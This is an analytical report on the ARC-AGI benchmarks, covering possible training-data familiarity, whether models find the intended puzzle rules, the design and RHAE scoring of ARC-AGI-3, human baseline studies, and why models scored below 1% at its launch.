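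This shows that the model was familiar with ARC data, but not how it became familiar. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could learn which number stands for which color from any program on the web that draws them. The evidence also doesn't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without this familiarity, since knowing that 3 is green does not help anyone find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify the effect.

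Some companies have disclosed part of how they trained their models. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public ARC-AGI-1 data but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. The model scored 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1, more than twice its score on ARC-AGI-2. Training on the ARC-AGI-1 data may still have helped prepare it for ARC-AGI-2, because the training puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 include hundreds from ARC-AGI-1.

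*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a forum post about the o3 preview, argues that training on the public puzzles turned ARC-AGI into a test of memorised rules and probably accounted for most of o3's score. Later results don't support the claim that it accounted for most of the score, since the o3 that OpenAI eventually released solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 without direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure was likely, but that alone was clearly not enough, since GPT-4o also came out years after the puzzles went online and solved very few of them.

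### Which rules do the models use?

A model can also get the right grid for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, examines how often this happens. It uses 480 test items from ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule in words as well as the output grid, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

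With medium effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, but lower for Claude (19%) and people (7%). In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits every example and gives the right answer only because of which digits happen to stand for which colours.

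The gap between models and people is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, people's share of unintended rules would be 26%. People also saw pictures while the models saw digits, and a person who saw only digits might start sorting them too. Nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers did come with the intended rule.

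When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy on the output grids understated how often they identified the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles and the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

A later study from the same group, *PotARCin*, tested newer models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual output grid, it set five further tasks for each puzzle:

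- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new input-output pairs follow it;
- invent a new pair;
- repair a damaged pair;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The group also made 50 new puzzles by hand, called P-ARC. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model succeeded.

| Model | Public puzzles, output grid | Public puzzles, all five further tasks | New puzzles, output grid |
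|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 |

Part of the drop in the middle column occurs because the chance of failure adds up across tasks. A model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. The models also did each task in a fresh conversation, so they had to infer the rule again every time. Still, the failures are hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the rule. GPT-5.4 wrote 639 programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's original grids, including the test grid. When asked separately to invent a new example of the same rule, it failed in 113 of those cases.

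The scores on the new puzzles are more directly relevant to the charge of overfitting, but they are hard to interpret because the new puzzles are also harder. The researchers place their difficulty between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but did not measure it on outside volunteers. If they are right, Claude Opus 4.6 should score between its 93% on ARC-AGI-1 and its 69–75% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 64%, which hints that familiarity helped on the official tests. However, it ran at low effort on the new puzzles and had one attempt at each instead of two, which could easily explain the gap.

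Mondorf and colleagues also checked whether models had really found the rule, by giving each of their 1,600 new puzzles ten test inputs instead of the usual one or two. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all inputs. It solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

The model would have solved all ten inputs for about 63% of the puzzles if it had either understood each rule perfectly or missed it entirely, and for about 1% if its successes had been scattered at random. The actual result was in between, so the model often had a rule that worked for only some inputs, or made mistakes applying the right one. Official ARC-AGI scores can't show this because each puzzle has so few test inputs.

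The study also compared its new puzzles with the original ConceptARC set, which has been public since 2023. The eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the old set and 31% on the new one. Exposure to the old puzzles may explain some of the gap, but the new puzzles also differ in design. The counting puzzles, for instance, show the count as stripes laid over the grid, which may be harder.

### Changing the symbols

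Beger and colleagues tried a simpler check on GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit in the grids with a punctuation mark, such as an exclamation mark for 0, which left the logic of the puzzles unchanged. In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5%. On average, the model lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2.

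The researchers call this experiment preliminary and conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted models to the digits. That is plausible, especially since the researchers had seen models use the order of the digits as a clue. But ordinary text also contains far more grids of numbers than grids of punctuation, so models might do worse with punctuation even if they had never been trained on an ARC puzzle.

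Practice may also account for some of the remaining score, because changing the symbols makes the format harder to recognise but leaves the rules the same. A model that had practised on thousands of puzzles about falling objects would still benefit when the objects are made of ampersands.

### Does practice count against a model?

Defenders of the scores can point out that every hidden puzzle is new, so no model can have memorised the answer. This is a good argument against pure memorisation, particularly for ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine several rules. There are far too many possible combinations for brute-force search to check them all, and a million practice puzzles could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Practice would have taught a model the individual rules and the habit of looking for them, but to solve most of the hidden puzzles it must still work out which rules apply.

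Another reply is that people practise too, through years of jigsaws, board games and school exercises. This makes the comparison between people and models imperfect, but the amounts of practice differ enormously. The volunteers who solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had no training on the format, while a model may have seen millions of examples.

Learning a general skill at puzzles is arguably different from memorising answers, and may be much of what we mean by learning to reason. Some evidence suggests that models form general ideas about these puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar states even when they looked different. In the middle layers of the network, the states for two puzzles with the same operation were closer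 together than those for two puzzles with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. They did not test whether the model uses this structure to find its answers.

We would expect this structure from a model that reasons about operations, but also from one that had practised on a million generated puzzles. Whether we should call the result reasoning depends on how far it carries over to other tasks. If practice on coloured grids also makes a model better at unfamiliar games or at finding faults in software, the model has learned something general rather than just the test.

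The evidence so far shows that the models do not merely recall answers, but familiarity with the format and with common rules probably raised their scores. The size of this effect is unknown, and these studies could not have measured it because none compared a model that had practised with an otherwise identical model that had not.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A developer could train two versions of the same model with the same amount of computing. One would practise on ARC-style puzzles. For the other, the developer would remove the public puzzles, any generated ones and web pages about them from the training data, and replace them with an equal amount of reasoning practice in other subjects. The developer would then test both versions on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 set and on new puzzles that need the same basic concepts but look quite different, such as puzzles with shapes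 on a hexagonal board. People who had seen neither kind of puzzle would first try both sets to make sure they were equally hard.

If the two versions scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2, practice on similar puzzles would have made little difference. If the practised version was far ahead on ARC-AGI-2 but not on the new puzzles, it would have learned the test. If it was ahead on both, it would have learned something more general from the practice.

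Controlled variations could make the result more informative. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends changing a puzzle in known ways and checking whether the solver's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, a model that relies on familiar appearances would tend to fail if the puzzle looked different but kept the same rule. If only the rule changed, the model would tend to apply the old one.

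Only the companies can run the full experiment on their largest models, since nobody else can retrain them. Other researchers could run it on a smaller scale with an open-weight model. They would start from a version without reasoning training, then add that training with and without ARC puzzles. They would also have to search the original training data for ARC puzzles, which they can do only if the developer has published it.

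## How does ARC-AGI-3 work, and how is it scored?

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to practise for by replacing the grid puzzles with 135 small games, most of them hidden and deliberately unlike the public ones. The test also measures learning efficiency more directly than the share of puzzles solved could, because players have to gather experience by making moves, and the scoring rule counts those moves.

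### The games

Each game, or environment, takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so players can think for any length of time between moves. They use no language and are meant to need only the core knowledge priors. Players have up to five keys, a mouse click and, in some games, an undo button. Four of the keys usually stand for directions. The fifth might rotate an object, pick it up or fire something, depending on the game. Players can see which controls a game uses, but they have to find out which cells respond to clicks.

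Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal. At launch, a model's prompt contained little more than a statement that it was playing a game and had to win. Players must solve each game's levels in order. The first level is usually a kind of tutorial, and later levels recombine elements of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, and each game has six to ten.

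ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. A player must explore, because it learns only by trying things. It must build a model of the game that predicts what a move will do in a new situation. It must set its own goal, with almost no feedback until a level ends. It must also plan a series of moves and correct the plan when something unexpected happens.

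One level of the public game sc25 shows how these fit together. *OPINE-World* (2026) reprints an AI agent's notes on the level. The agent is a version of Claude Opus 4.8 whose harness has it write a program that predicts the game. The player steers a square piece, four cells wide, towards a corridor only two cells high. A box and a gate block the corridor, which has a dock at the far end. The player can also complete two patterns, a diamond and a column.

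The agent completed the column first, which fired a projectile. The shot missed because the piece was too big to line up with the corridor. Four moves later the agent completed the diamond, and the piece shrank. From these two experiments it worked out that each pattern has its own effect, determined by the pattern's colour. It also had to guess that the dock was the goal. It then planned to shrink the piece, line it up, fire down the corridor to clear the box and the gate, and drive right into the dock, which only works in that order. The agent finished all six levels of sc25 in 256 moves, compared with 350 for the human baseline.

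Other games work differently. In lp85, each button rearranges a set of tokens in a fixed way. In s5i5, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured bars. tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Knowing how to solve one of these games helps little with the next, apart from general habits such as testing each control once.

### Public and hidden games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which are mainly a demonstration, 55 semi-private games, and 55 private games. The semi-private and private games together outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

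The three test sets of ARC-AGI-2 were similar in kind, but the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones. They are harder, use a wider range of mechanics and share few of those mechanics with the public games. A developer who generates a million variations on sc25 should therefore gain little on the semi-private set. A developer could still generate unfamiliar games and practice on those.

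The foundation never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, because anyone can study those games. To demonstrate the problem, it published a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. Outside researchers have access only to these games, so their results, such as OPINE-World's 78.4%, are not comparable with official scores, and they cannot check how different the hidden games are.

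### Could a player win by luck?

The foundation accepts a level only if a random player would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries, because if players could win by pressing keys at random, the level wouldn't test exploration. To check this, the foundation's software maps the situations a player can reach. It tries every valid action from the starting position, records each resulting situation, and repeats the process from each new one, merging duplicates. On a small level, this produces a complete map, from which the software can calculate the exact probability that a random player wins. On larger levels, it can still put bounds on that probability.

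At least one level exceeds the limit. The foundation illustrates the method with the first level of ls20, where the probability is 1 in 355, nearly 30 times the limit. The level is introductory and the game dates from the benchmark's 2025 preview, so the limit may have come later or may not apply to introductory levels.

Random play is also a weak baseline. The winner of the preview competition trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions. The system completed 18 levels of the hidden preview games with no apparent understanding of them. This kind of search needs a great many moves, and the foundation relies on the scoring rule to penalise it.

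### How the score works

The score is called RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency, pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any move that affects the game, so reasoning and calculations between moves don't count. Only a person's or model's first run on a game counts, because a second run would partly measure memory, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

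The foundation sets a human baseline for each level, which is the median number of actions taken by the first-time players who finished it. If the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts.

Suppose that the baseline for a level is h actions and that an agent finishes it in a actions. Then

level score S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. If a game has n levels and the agent finishes the first k of them, then

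game score = the smaller of (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first expression is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The second is a ceiling that depends only on how many levels the agent finished. The total score is the plain average of all the game scores.

Here is an example with five levels, of which the agent finishes three.

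| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | — | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | — | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.83. Dividing that by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a game score of about 12%, although the agent finished 60% of the levels. Without the squaring, it would score 20%. If all levels had equal weight, it would score 27% with squaring and 37% without. Matching the human baseline on all three levels would have raised its score only to 40%, the maximum for finishing three levels out of five.

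The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, the first level takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth takes about 50. If the foundation scored a game by its total actions, a small inefficiency on the sixth level would outweigh the entire first level.

In official tests, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. In the example, the agent had up to 100 actions for the third level. The foundation sets this limit because running one advanced model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

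### How the rule changed

ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights to its scoring software on March 9, shortly before the launch. Until then, an agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline got half the credit for a level instead of a quarter.

At launch, the scoring rule used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. A few weeks later, on April 14, the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. The first version of the foundation's paper on the benchmark has the old baseline, and a later version has the new one.

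ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. The first is that luck could affect the baseline. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without the information they needed, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. With the second-best player as the baseline, everyone else was in effect compared with someone who had guessed right. The second reason is that one weak level could drag down the score of an otherwise excellent run. For example, a player who comfortably beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game, but takes 25 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20, scores 88% under the old maximum and 98% under the new one.

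The ceiling on game scores became necessary once a level could score more than 100%. Without it, a player who did very well on four levels out of five could have scored 77%, instead of the 67% that finishing four levels is worth. *Witness* (2026), which applies the same rule to a different set of games, points out that a surplus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another, but never for an unsolved level.

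ARC Prize says the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is trivial for a person but more than the entire score of the models of the time. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) cites launch scores of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26% for GPT-5.4, while the revised version of the foundation's paper gives 0.50% and 0.20%, respectively. The new rule can raise a given run's score but cannot lower it, so something else must have changed for GPT-5.4, perhaps the run itself or the games. Other comparisons between scores from before and after the April changes need similar care. When OPINE-World's developers checked rival systems' public results, they excluded two because those two used the old maximum and older versions of 15 games.

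### Does the 1.15 limit apply before or after squaring?

A level score is the ratio h/a squared, then limited to 1.15. The formula in the revised paper is wrong because it applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of up to 132%, although the surrounding text gives the maximum as 115%. The official scoring rules square first, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, writes the formula the same way. The best evidence comes from *OPINE-World*, which recalculated 1,296 published level scores this way and got the published values.

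In practice the difference is small. An agent reaches the maximum when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Under the other reading, it would have needed 13% fewer and would have had slightly more surplus to offset its weak levels.

Under this limit, an AI can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a 100% score means matching or beating the baseline on every level of every game. If the player in the earlier example had taken 23 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 20, its surplus from the first four levels would still have raised its game score to 100%.

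### Objections to the scoring rule

Most of the criticism concerns the squaring. The forum post *momom2's shortform* argues that the rule punishes below-human performance quadratically for no good reason, and that the score becomes informative only when a model is already close to human level. The foundation replies that a linear rule would give too much credit for extensive trial and error. An agent that needed twice as many actions as people would score 50%, which would make it look much closer to human performance than it is. The foundation based its rule on a measure from robot navigation that compares the shortest path with the path the robot took, but that measure does not square the ratio.

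Because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that improved at a steady rate would seem to make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. For example, an agent that finishes every level and always takes the same multiple of the human baseline scores 1% at ten times the baseline, 4% at five times, 25% at twice, and 100% when it matches the baseline. Halving its actions from ten times to five times the baseline therefore adds 3 points, while halving them from twice the baseline to the baseline adds 75.

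The level weights have a similar effect. The foundation gives later levels more weight because they usually require a fuller understanding of the game, while early levels are introductory and can sometimes be solved by chance (1 in 355 for ls20). This is reasonable, but it makes early signs of ability hard to see. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first level of all 25 public games and got no further would solve 14% of the levels but score 3.5%. If it took twice as many actions as the human baseline, it would score 0.9%. A score below 1% could therefore mean that an agent solved the first level of every game or that it solved almost nothing.

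Because the score combines completion with efficiency, it also does not show which of the two is lacking. The agent in the table scored 12% by finishing three of the five levels, and it did not understand the later ones. An agent that understood the whole game but learned slowly would get the same score if it finished every level with nearly three times as many actions as people. VISTA's developers report the total number of actions alongside RHAE because runs with the same score can differ in efficiency. Reporting the share of levels completed would be just as useful.

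The rule is no more informative at the top of the scale. In momom2's view, it comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches people, because it gives hardly any credit for doing better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later used on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but its score of 98.6% did not reflect this. The foundation limits the credit because a player might stumble on a shortcut. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a trick that takes two, an unlimited score for that level would outweigh the scores for the rest of the game. The limit prevents this, but it also denies credit to systems that really are better than people.

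momom2 also finds the baseline noisy, because on some levels it is close to the best possible play and on others far from it. The number of finishers is part of the problem. Only two of the twelve people who tried sp80 completed its last level, so the slower of those two alone sets the baseline for the level that counts most. Using the median makes this less of a problem on levels that many people finished, but it can't help much with two.

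The cut-off at five times the baseline has drawn criticism because it stops a model from solving a level slowly. The foundation considers the loss negligible because a model that finished a level after using more than five times the baseline would get less than 4% for it anyway. But levels unlock in order, so a model that runs out of actions on one level also loses its chance at the later ones, which are worth more. For example, a model that needed six times the baseline on the third level of five, but would have matched people on the last two, would lose up to 60 points on that game because of the cut-off.

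In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that advanced models behave in roughly this all-or-nothing way. Once they understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. So although a model that is lost on level 3 will usually be lost on level 4, it might instead spend a very long time learning one new mechanic and then play well. In that case, the cut-off would turn slow learning into a failure to finish the game.

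## How well do people do on these tests?

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle or game. But in both of its studies, participants failed a large share of the tasks they tried.

A group can reach 100% even if its members do much worse. Suppose ten people try every puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. Each person then scores about 50%, but there is a 99% chance that at least two of them solve a given puzzle. If the organisers drop the puzzles that fewer than two people solved, the group's score is 100%. The foundation chose its tasks this way, so the 100% reflects the condition for including a task and is a poor measure of how well the average participant did.

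The condition also lets in some very hard puzzles by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, at least two of them will solve it about a quarter of the time, and the puzzle will pass. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem and notes that more than 300 of the candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 had fewer than two solvers.

Two people tried the original private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, its results table listed human scores of 98% on the old test and 100% on the new one. These figures don't show that the new test is easier, because the 98% is one capable person's score and the 100% describes a group.

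### The ARC-AGI-2 study

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending and another $5 for each puzzle they solved. How well they did had no clear relationship with their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background.

The study covered 1,417 candidate puzzles. A puzzle passed if two people each solved it within two attempts, the same number that models get. About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid, and those passed if two people each solved at least one of the grids. Chollet and colleagues say that each puzzle in the three test sets was completed by two testers, so it is unclear whether any puzzle was included based on partial solutions.

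The foundation has published four different averages from this study:

| Average | What it measures | Which puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Average score of the human panel, with two attempts per puzzle | Semi-private set |
| 62% | Share of all attempts at a test grid that succeeded | All candidates, including rejected ones |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at a test grid that succeeded | Puzzles that passed selection |
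| 75% | Success rate on each puzzle, averaged over puzzles | Puzzles that passed selection |

The 66% figure has caused some confusion. In the first version of their report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. In the January 2026 version, they wrote that all participants together solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The second measure differs because it counts someone who tried fifty grids five times as much as someone who tried ten.

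The 75% is higher because it gives every puzzle equal weight. If two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and five solve it, the average success rate per puzzle is 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts (58%) succeeded.

The 60% figure is the best one to compare with model scores because it comes from the same hidden puzzles that the foundation uses to test models. It is less exact than it looks, because the foundation published it in March 2025, before the study ended, and did not explain how it calculated the average.

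The forum post argues that the real average on the semi-private set was 53% or lower. It divides the number of people who solved each semi-private task, about 4.8 as read from a chart, by the nine or ten people who tried each task, according to Chollet and colleagues. Nine or ten is probably too high. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. Dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 puzzles gives 9.5, so the "nine or ten" probably counts a person twice if a puzzle had two grids. Dividing by 7.3 instead gives an average of 66%, although the semi-private puzzles may have had more or fewer attempts than the rest.

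All these averages probably understate what participants could have done. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles, as the post points out. Working on each puzzle until it was solved would have raised their scores but earned them less.

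Ambiguous puzzles can't explain much of the human failure rate, because GPT-6.2 later found the intended answer to 95.8% of the semi-private puzzles. The post had predicted that no system would ever pass 95%. It suggests that some puzzles may have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. ARC Prize does say it allows two attempts partly because some puzzles are ambiguous.

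Models had overtaken the average participant by March 2026, when the best scored above 80%. It is harder to say whether they have overtaken the most capable people. Participants tried 33 test grids each on average, so the study doesn't show how one very good solver would do on a full set of 120 puzzles. Comparing a single model's score with the group's 100% is also unfair, because the equivalent for AI would be to test several different models and count every puzzle that at least two of them solved.

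### The ARC-AGI-3 study

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize needed people who had never played the games. It had records of online play from the 2025 preview, but some of those players may have tried a game anonymously before logging in, so it decided to run a controlled study instead.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. The foundation's blog post from the same month puts the number of people at 458, and neither source explains the difference. Participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had the same short prompt as the models, and the foundation did not tell them they were taking an AI test.

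Each participant had one attempt at a game, but could restart the current level at any time. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. Ten people tried each game, according to the paper, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. Developers revised the games that failed and could submit them again. The final benchmark has 135 games, about a third of the candidates.

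The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed through the games, giving up on hard ones to reach easier ones. It thought these participants had misunderstood how they would be paid, but they may have understood, since moving on from a hard game is a sensible way to earn more $5 bonuses. Milder forms of this behaviour probably remain in the data. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones, so most people who failed had stopped long before the time limit.

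Other choices in the study make people's results look better. The study excluded play sessions of 30 actions or fewer, so people who gave up almost at once did not count as failures, and the completion rate was higher than it would otherwise have been.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players reached the end. The hidden games are harder for people too, so their completion rate may well be lower.

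The completion rate understates how well some players did. In bp35, which has nine levels, four of the twelve people who did not finish failed only on the last level. Under the official scoring rule, completing the first eight levels earns a score of up to 80%.

### Learning by playing

People can also finish these games under more relaxed conditions. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recruited participants online, gave them up to an hour for each public game and asked them to think aloud. The dataset has 144 completed runs by 64 people and covers all 25 games. It contains no failed runs, and the researchers screened out anyone who could not finish a practice game in ten minutes, so it shows how successful players learn but not what share of people succeed.

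Even these players made many false starts. The researchers counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or an intermediate step, and the players recovered from 916 of them. On 79 occasions, players said that they did not understand a rule and had no explanation for it. After a game mechanism first took effect, players took an average of 91 actions to show that they had recognised it, while AI agents with specialised harnesses took 24. This may be partly because agents write down their conclusions, while people don't voice every thought.

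The games are meant to require only core knowledge priors, but in about a quarter of the runs, players compared something in the game to things they knew from elsewhere. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Experience with other games therefore both helped and hurt the human results somewhat. Liu and colleagues found such analogies about as often in the successful runs of AI agents.

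### Who sets the baseline?

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, which makes it harder to match than the word "median" suggests.

For example, suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and the other six give up. The baseline is 40, the higher of the two middle counts. A model that needs 40 actions scores 100% on the level, although it did better than seven of the ten people. The median person among all ten did not complete the level.

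Under the same scoring rule, the two fastest people each score the maximum of 115%, the third scores 100%, the fourth scores 44%, and the other six score zero. Their average is 37%, on a scale where 100% is supposed to represent human performance. If the baseline were still the second-best player and the maximum still 100%, the average would be 28%.

This effect grows over the course of a game. Nearly everyone completes the first level, so its baseline is close to a typical participant's performance. By the last level, many players have dropped out, and those who remain are probably better than average. Later levels also count more toward the score, which adds to the effect. In lf52, for instance, only 4 of 11 players completed the tenth level, which counts ten times as much as the first.

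A player who matches the baseline on average still scores a little below 100%. If someone needs 20% fewer actions than the baseline on half the levels and 20% more on the other half, their level scores average 92%, because the maximum limits how much they gain on the faster levels and squaring further lowers their scores on the slower ones.

ARC Prize's scoring documentation describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance". A model that scores 100% has therefore roughly matched people who were good enough to complete each level. The later finding that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels is also a comparison with those people.

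### The average player's score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at 48%, based on the foundation's published game logs. The article does not show the calculation, and OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because it was defending its own models' performance. momom2 had earlier estimated 40–80% from the graphs in the foundation's paper.

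By a rough calculation from the published completion counts, the average over the 25 public games would be between 59% and 64% if every player had scored the maximum for the number of levels they finished. The figure is a range because the foundation's table lists only the ten best results for games with more than ten players. The upper part of momom2's range is therefore impossible. Many players also needed more actions than the baseline, which lowers the average, so 48% is quite plausible.

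This figure can be used to compare models with a typical participant only on the public games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on those games in the company's own setup, not far below the average tester. Official model scores come from the harder semi-private games, for which nobody has published an average human score. If people also do worse on those games, a model could beat the average tester with an official score well below 48%.

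At launch, the foundation compared people at 100% with AI below 1%, but the two figures used different measures. The 100% was the share of games that at least two people had finished, with no penalty for extra actions. The AI figure was an efficiency score for a single model. On that score, the average person would have received roughly 48% on the public games. This is still far above the AI result, and no reasonable choice of human baseline would have closed the gap.

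## Why did models score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at first?

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it published scores for four leading models on the 55 semi-private games. The revised *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching the human baseline on the first level of six games and failing everything else.

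The foundation attributed the low scores to the models' reasoning and studied recordings of their play to find the errors. OpenAI later attributed its model's low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Both explanations have good evidence, but they are hard to separate because a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will reason badly.

### The 2025 preview

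The launch scores looked especially poor beside a result from the year before. In the summer of 2025, the foundation released three public preview games and ran a month-long competition on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the winner at 12.58%. The winner was the small network that learned which actions change the picture, and it contained no language model. Its score was about 25 times what the best language models scored at launch, though the two results may not be directly comparable.

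The two results aren't comparable, though. The games were different, and the foundation concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search. The preview scoring also didn't include the squaring or the level weights. If the winner had been equally inefficient on every level, squaring alone would have cut its score from 12.58% to 1.6%. The winner also took 255,964 actions over three games, while people typically need a few hundred per game. In the launch test, the foundation would probably have stopped it on many levels for using more than five times the human baseline.

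Entries that used language models did better in the preview than the ranking suggests. The best of them scored 8.04%, completing 5 levels in 11,890 actions. The winner completed 18 levels but took far more actions. Another entry scored 3.70% for finishing a single level in 79 actions. Under the launch rules, completing the first level of one game out of three would have earned at most 1.6%.

### What the replays showed

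The foundation's evidence for faulty reasoning comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays. Both models were slightly newer than those tested at launch but did no better. On the semi-private set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The team collected the moves and written reasoning from the models' runs on the public games and wrote a winning strategy for each game. It had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the reasoning with the strategy and look for where the model went wrong. The agents then looked for patterns across the games and the two models, and a person checked the findings.

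Models most often failed by identifying what an action does without working out how it helps to win. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified by move 4 that one key rotated the bucket, and by move 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout and spent its moves testing ideas from Breakout. Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong come up in other replays. Liu and colleagues found that people make such comparisons too, but that successful players recovered from most of their false starts.

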